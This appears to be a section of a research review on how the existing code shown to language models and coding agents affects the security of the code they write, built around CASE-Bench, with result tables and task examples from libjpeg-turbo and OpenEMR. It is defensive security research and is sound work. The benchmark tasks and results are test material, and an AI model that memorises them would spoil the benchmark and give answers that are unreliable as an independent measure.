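The choice of existing code matters moderately on average, and in some tasks it determines whether the new code is secure. The best evidence comes from CASE-Bench, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues introduced in November 2026. It changes only the existing code the model sees and keeps the task, instructions and tests fixed. Unlike the C and C++ experiment by Sun and colleagues, it also has a neutral baseline, so it can measure the benefit of good examples and the harm of bad ones separately.

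### Filling a gap with different code in view

The researchers built 145 tasks from 144 published vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each task, they took the last version of the project before the fix, cut out the region that the fix changed (a median of 10 lines) and described what the missing code should do, without naming any attack or defence. The model gets this description, the rest of the file and a selection of other code from the project. Because this version predates the fix, it can contain other code with the same flaw, as it does in 74 of the tasks.

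The researchers build, test and attack each program, then sort it into one of the four categories described in the first section, which range from code that doesn't build to secure code. In every task, the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests but the exploit worked against it, while the developers' fix passed the tests and blocked the exploit. Code that rejected every request always failed the functional tests.

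Two experts marked the safeguards and insecure exemplars in each project. Yu and colleagues proposed four ways in which such code could affect the result:

- Exposure: the model sees a safeguard and uses it.
- Imitation: the model sees an insecure exemplar and repeats its flaw.
- Dilution: so much unrelated code surrounds a safeguard that the model overlooks it.
- Priming: text about security changes the output even though it has nothing to do with the task.

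### A GIF with no width

One task comes from libjpeg-turbo, software for JPEG images. It includes cjpeg, a program that converts other image formats to JPEG. As Red Hat's *CVE-2021-20205* describes, a crafted GIF could make cjpeg divide by zero and crash. Commander (2021), in *cjpeg*, fixed this by rejecting images with no width or height. A simplified version of the first of his two checks is:

```c
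w = read_number(header, 0);
h = read_number(header, 2);
if (w == 0 || h == 0)      /* the fix */
    stop_with_error("Empty GIF image");
```

The task is to write code that reads the image's dimensions, and the description doesn't mention that they might be zero. Other image readers in the same project, including one for the Targa format, already reject zero dimensions.

Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 four selections of code that didn't include such a check. Its programs passed every functional test, but a zero-width GIF broke them in every run. With a fifth selection, which contained the Targa reader, the model reproduced the check and the attack failed in every run. The retrieval method had picked the Targa reader because it resembled the GIF reader, so it could just as well have picked a similar reader with no check.

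### Retrieval helps function more than security

The main experiment compared 13 ways of choosing which code to show, plus six controls, on six models with three attempts per task. Most methods had a limit of 8,000 added tokens. The table shows the most informative conditions, and its last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Added to the target file | Working programs | Working and secure | Exploitable share of working programs |
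|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.9% | 12.6% | 78% |
| Security code from an unrelated project | 56.2% | 12.9% | 77% |
| A general security reminder | 55.1% | 13.9% | 75% |
| Up to 128,000 tokens of the project | 60.9% | 12.1% | 80% |
| Functional retrieval, method with most working programs | 65.1% | 14.9% | 77% |
| Functional retrieval, method with most secure programs | 63.8% | 16.3% | 74% |
| Security knowledge from vulnerability databases | 58.8% | 16.8% | 71% |
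| The path of untrusted input, with its checks | 61.2% | 18.1% | 70% |
| Safeguards and input path marked by experts | 62.3% | 24.8% | 60% |

The models did badly even with nothing added, partly because every task comes from a place where programmers had already made the mistake.

Eleven of the methods choose code that should help the new code work, such as code that looks similar or that the file imports. They changed the share of working programs by −4.8 to +8.2 percentage points and the share of secure ones by −1.1 to +3.7. None of the changes in security was statistically significant. The method with the most working programs gained 8.2 points, but 5.9 of those points came from programs that worked but were exploitable.

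*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had already reported this pattern in five models on 105 Java tasks. Retrieval sometimes made the code work better but had negligible benefits for security. CASE-Bench extends the result to more languages and more retrieval methods, and adds an exploit check.

The only method with a statistically significant gain in security finds untrusted values that reach the gap and traces them to a sensitive operation, such as a database write. It retrieves the code along that path, including any conditions that can stop execution before the operation. Wang and colleagues had also retrieved code along data paths, but often got worse results than with plain text matching. The conditions may explain the difference. When Yu and colleagues removed them from the retrieved code and kept the rest of the path, the gain shrank from 6.0 points to 1.2.

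Showing the model the data path helped most when security depended on a project-specific rule. On access-control tasks, 9.3% of programs were secure with the data path, compared with 2.0% with the target file alone, 2.9% with the best functional retrieval and 3.1% with general security knowledge.

One of these tasks comes from OpenEMR, software for medical records, where any logged-in user could amend a patient's record. The permission that the new code should have checked appeared in only one other file, and the pages most similar to the target had no check at all. Out of 18 attempts per condition, the models wrote:

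- no secure program with the target file alone
- at most 3 with any functional retrieval method, since most of them favoured the unchecked pages
- 1 with general security knowledge, which led models to check only that the user was logged in, or to demand administrator rights and lock out the clinician
- 6 with the data path
- 12 with the code that the experts had marked

This is the access-control task with the largest differences between conditions, so it shows how the problem arises rather than how often.

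### Adding and removing one piece at a time

To find out which code mattered, the researchers changed one element of the expert-marked context at a time and tested three of the models. Removing one kind of safeguard lowered the share of secure programs by 3.9 to 8.1 percentage points, with the largest drop when they removed functions that provide the protection themselves. These drops changed little when irrelevant code of the same length filled the space, so the shorter context didn't cause them. Of the programs that no longer counted as secure, 56% to 62% were correct but exploitable. The rest stopped working, so some of the removed code had also helped the programs function.

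On the 74 tasks with an insecure exemplar, adding one to the context raised the share of correct-but-exploitable programs by 6.3 points, even though the safeguard was still there. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same place raised it by 0.6 points. This comparison measures copying directly, because the exemplars were real code from the same project and the control rules out the extra length as an explanation. Adding an exemplar to the best functional retrieval method's selection raised the share by slightly less, 4.8 points, perhaps because some of those selections already contained one.

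These results support exposure and imitation. Priming seems weak, since security code from another project changed the share of secure programs by only 0.3 points. The evidence on dilution is mixed. Appending up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code raised the correct-but-exploitable rate by at most 0.9 points, but putting the safeguard in the middle of the context lowered security by 0.6 points in a 4,000-token context and by 5.9 points in a 64,000-token one. Giving the safeguard a neutral name lowered security by 3.1 points, so models seem to recognise some safeguards by names like `check_permission`.

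### Why more context can hurt

With one similarity-based method, the share of secure programs rose from 13.5% with no retrieved code to 16.6% with 8,000 tokens, then fell to 14.6% with 32,000. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the share of contexts with an insecure exemplar rose from 41% to 90%, presumably counting only the 74 tasks whose projects have one. The larger contexts also contained more of the functions that the real fix used, so missing information doesn't explain the decline.

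Yu and colleagues suggest that safeguards often sit in a different part of the project, such as a central permissions module, and don't look much like the code that needs them. Unfixed code that does a similar job is a closer match, so a similarity search tends to find more insecure examples as it goes further down its list.

By a rough calculation, copying could account for much of the 2.0-point fall in secure programs. If an exemplar raises the rate of exploitable code by 4.8 to 6.3 points, and the share of contexts containing one rises by 49 points on about half the tasks, exploitable code would increase by 1.2 to 1.6 points over all tasks. But a 2-point change could also be due to chance. The researchers estimated that even their main comparisons, which used twice as many models, could reliably detect only differences of about 5.6 points or more.

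### How often did imitation cause the failure?

The researchers used automatic rules to label about 22,000 correct but exploitable programs from the main experiment. They labelled 44% as missing a safeguard, meaning the context lacked the project code needed for a secure solution, and 19% as imitation, meaning the program closely resembled an insecure example in its context. A program could have more than one label.

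The 19% figure probably overstates copying, because a model can write code that resembles an exemplar without needing to see it. With functional retrieval, 9 in 100 programs had the imitation label. In the insertion experiment, adding one exemplar made about 6 more programs in 100 exploitable on the half of the tasks that had an exemplar. Across all tasks, the increase was about 3 in 100. The 9 and the 3 aren't strictly comparable, since an ordinary context may contain several exemplars and no safeguard. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 72% of the imitation labels and 94% of the missing-safeguard labels.

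Two of the six model configurations in CASE-Bench don't use reasoning, but Yu and colleagues don't report their results separately. Separate results, especially for the effect of an insecure exemplar, would have provided a rare comparison between models with and without reasoning, though the models may differ in other ways too.

### What agents looked at

Like retrieval, agents often miss relevant safeguards, even though they can search a whole project. The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SWE-agent, another agent program, with both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The agents read 16 to 26 times as much code as an 8,000-token context holds, but they saw the relevant safeguard in only 27 to 36% of runs. On tasks with an insecure exemplar, they saw such an exemplar in 43 to 51% of runs. About 71% of their searches were for functional terms, such as the name of a file format,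 and 9% were for security terms.

The agents wrote working code 2.7 to 7.1 points more often than the best functional retrieval for the same model, but their rate of secure code differed by only −1.3 to +0.5 points.

Seeing a safeguard helped only if the agent used it. Agents that saw and used one produced secure code in 34.5% of runs, compared with 15.8% for those that saw one but didn't use it and 12.7% for those that never saw one. Agents that saw an insecure exemplar wrote code that worked but was exploitable in 61.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for those that didn't. This difference is weaker evidence of copying than the insertion experiment, because the agents chose what to read, and such exemplars may be easier to come across in projects where the task is also harder to do safely.

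### What static analysis would have shown

In CASE-Bench, static analysis missed 40% of the exploitable programs, including some with off-by-one bounds checks. The retrieval method with the most working programs and the one that adds general security knowledge looked best under static analysis, while the data-path method and retrieval by Claude Code looked best when programs were tested with exploits. Yu and colleagues conclude that code can score well under static rules because it contains defensive patterns, whether or not those patterns stop the attack.

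Other studies have also found errors in static analysers' results. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two analysers with human reviews of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. The reviewers found the target flaw in 39% of the programs. CodeQL caught only 34% of these, and a third of its alarms were false. Semgrep classified 60% of the programs as secure, almost exactly the right total, but was correct about only 65% of individual programs. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), three static analysers missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of 44 samples.

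A clean scan is not strong evidence of security either. In *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026), a language model looked for flaws in 654 Python samples that two analysers had passed, and tried to exploit them. The model found at least partial evidence of an exploit in 95 samples (14.5%). The samples came from collections of risky and deliberately vulnerable code, so the rate in ordinary projects is probably lower.

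Earlier studies that used static analysers may have underestimated how often models write insecure code. In the GPT-4o sample, CodeQL would have reported a rate of 20% instead of 39%. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine studies of code generation from 2025, and eight had used static analysers, four of them with no manual inspection.

Checker errors also shrink the measured difference between two contexts, as the inaccurate judge's errors did in the BigVul experiment. With the error rates that static analysis had in CASE-Bench, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 7. Static analysis is therefore more likely to hide copying than to falsely suggest it, as long as the checker makes the same errors in both contexts. That may not hold if a bad example leads the model to replace a flaw the rules miss with one they catch.

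Checker errors are unlikely to explain the 94-point gap in the early Copilot study, because a checker that was often wrong couldn't have produced such a large difference. The original *A.S.E* result that long reasoning led to worse scores is less certain, because that benchmark used static rules and had no functional tests. The comparison is worth repeating with exploits.

### Why other experiments found larger effects

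The 6.3-point effect of an insecure exemplar is much smaller than the 35-point average gap that Sun and colleagues found in C and C++ projects, partly because the experiments changed different things. Yu and colleagues added one insecure exemplar and left the safeguard in place, while the C and C++ experiment switched all the similar code from secure to insecure, which also removed the good examples. If the effects of losing a safeguard and gaining an insecure exemplar are additive, the equivalent change in CASE-Bench would be 10 to 14 points.

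The share of secure programs also had less room to fall for the models in CASE-Bench. Even with the expert-marked code, only about a quarter of their programs were secure, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol started from 91% in the C and C++ projects.

How closely the example matches the task probably matters too. In the C and C++ experiment, the existing code did nearly the same job as the missing code. An exemplar in CASE-Bench must handle the same untrusted input and be open to the same attack, but it can do a different job. When the surrounding web applications were functionally unrelated to the task, the gap was 8 points, close to the CASE-Bench result.

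The code-library experiment by Lin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Adding one closely matched vulnerable example per request to the library raised GPT-4o's rate of vulnerable code from 26% to 42%, although the search returned vulnerable examples only 38% of the time. If the other requests were unaffected, the rate rose by about 42 percentage points when the model saw a vulnerable example. A language model judged the code's security, so the figure is approximate.

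Yu and colleagues don't break down their average effect of 6.3 points by how similar each exemplar was to the task, which would be the most direct test of this explanation. The average could come from a small effect on every task or from large effects on a few, like the GIF reader, where the right neighbouring code changed the result in every run.

The average also depends on the choice of tasks. The researchers favoured vulnerabilities they could reproduce, and six projects supplied 67 of the 145 tasks. The median vulnerability dates from 2020, so models may have seen many of the fixes in training. Rewriting 40 tasks without changing their meaning barely affected the results, but this doesn't rule out that the models remembered some fixes.

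### Choosing what to show

Code assistants should search for a project's safeguards directly instead of relying on similar code to contain them. Adding the missing safeguards to the code selected by the best functional retrieval method raised the share of secure programs by 5.9 percentage points. No functional method gained as much over showing the model the target file alone. Tools like *SEEK* retrieve general security knowledge, which is most useful for standard protections such as bounds checks but doesn't include which permission a particular hospital system requires.

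Yu and colleagues also recommend checking retrieved examples for the necessary safeguards before the model uses them as templates. Static analysis makes errors, but it may be good enough for this because a false alarm only means discarding one example. Rules written for each weakness detected 83% of the flaws in CASE-Bench's original vulnerable code. Static analysis would probably detect fewer if the weakness weren't known in advance.

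One suggestion for agents is to search for the relevant safeguards before editing sensitive code. Neither this nor checking examples has been tested yet, and a model can still ignore or misuse a safeguard after finding it. With the two security-focused retrieval methods, fewer programs failed because a safeguard was missing, but the number that ignored or misused one rose from about 11 to 21 per 100. In the OpenEMR task, four programs checked the right permission only after processing the request. A check on the finished code therefore needs to confirm that the safeguard runs before the operation it is supposed to protect.
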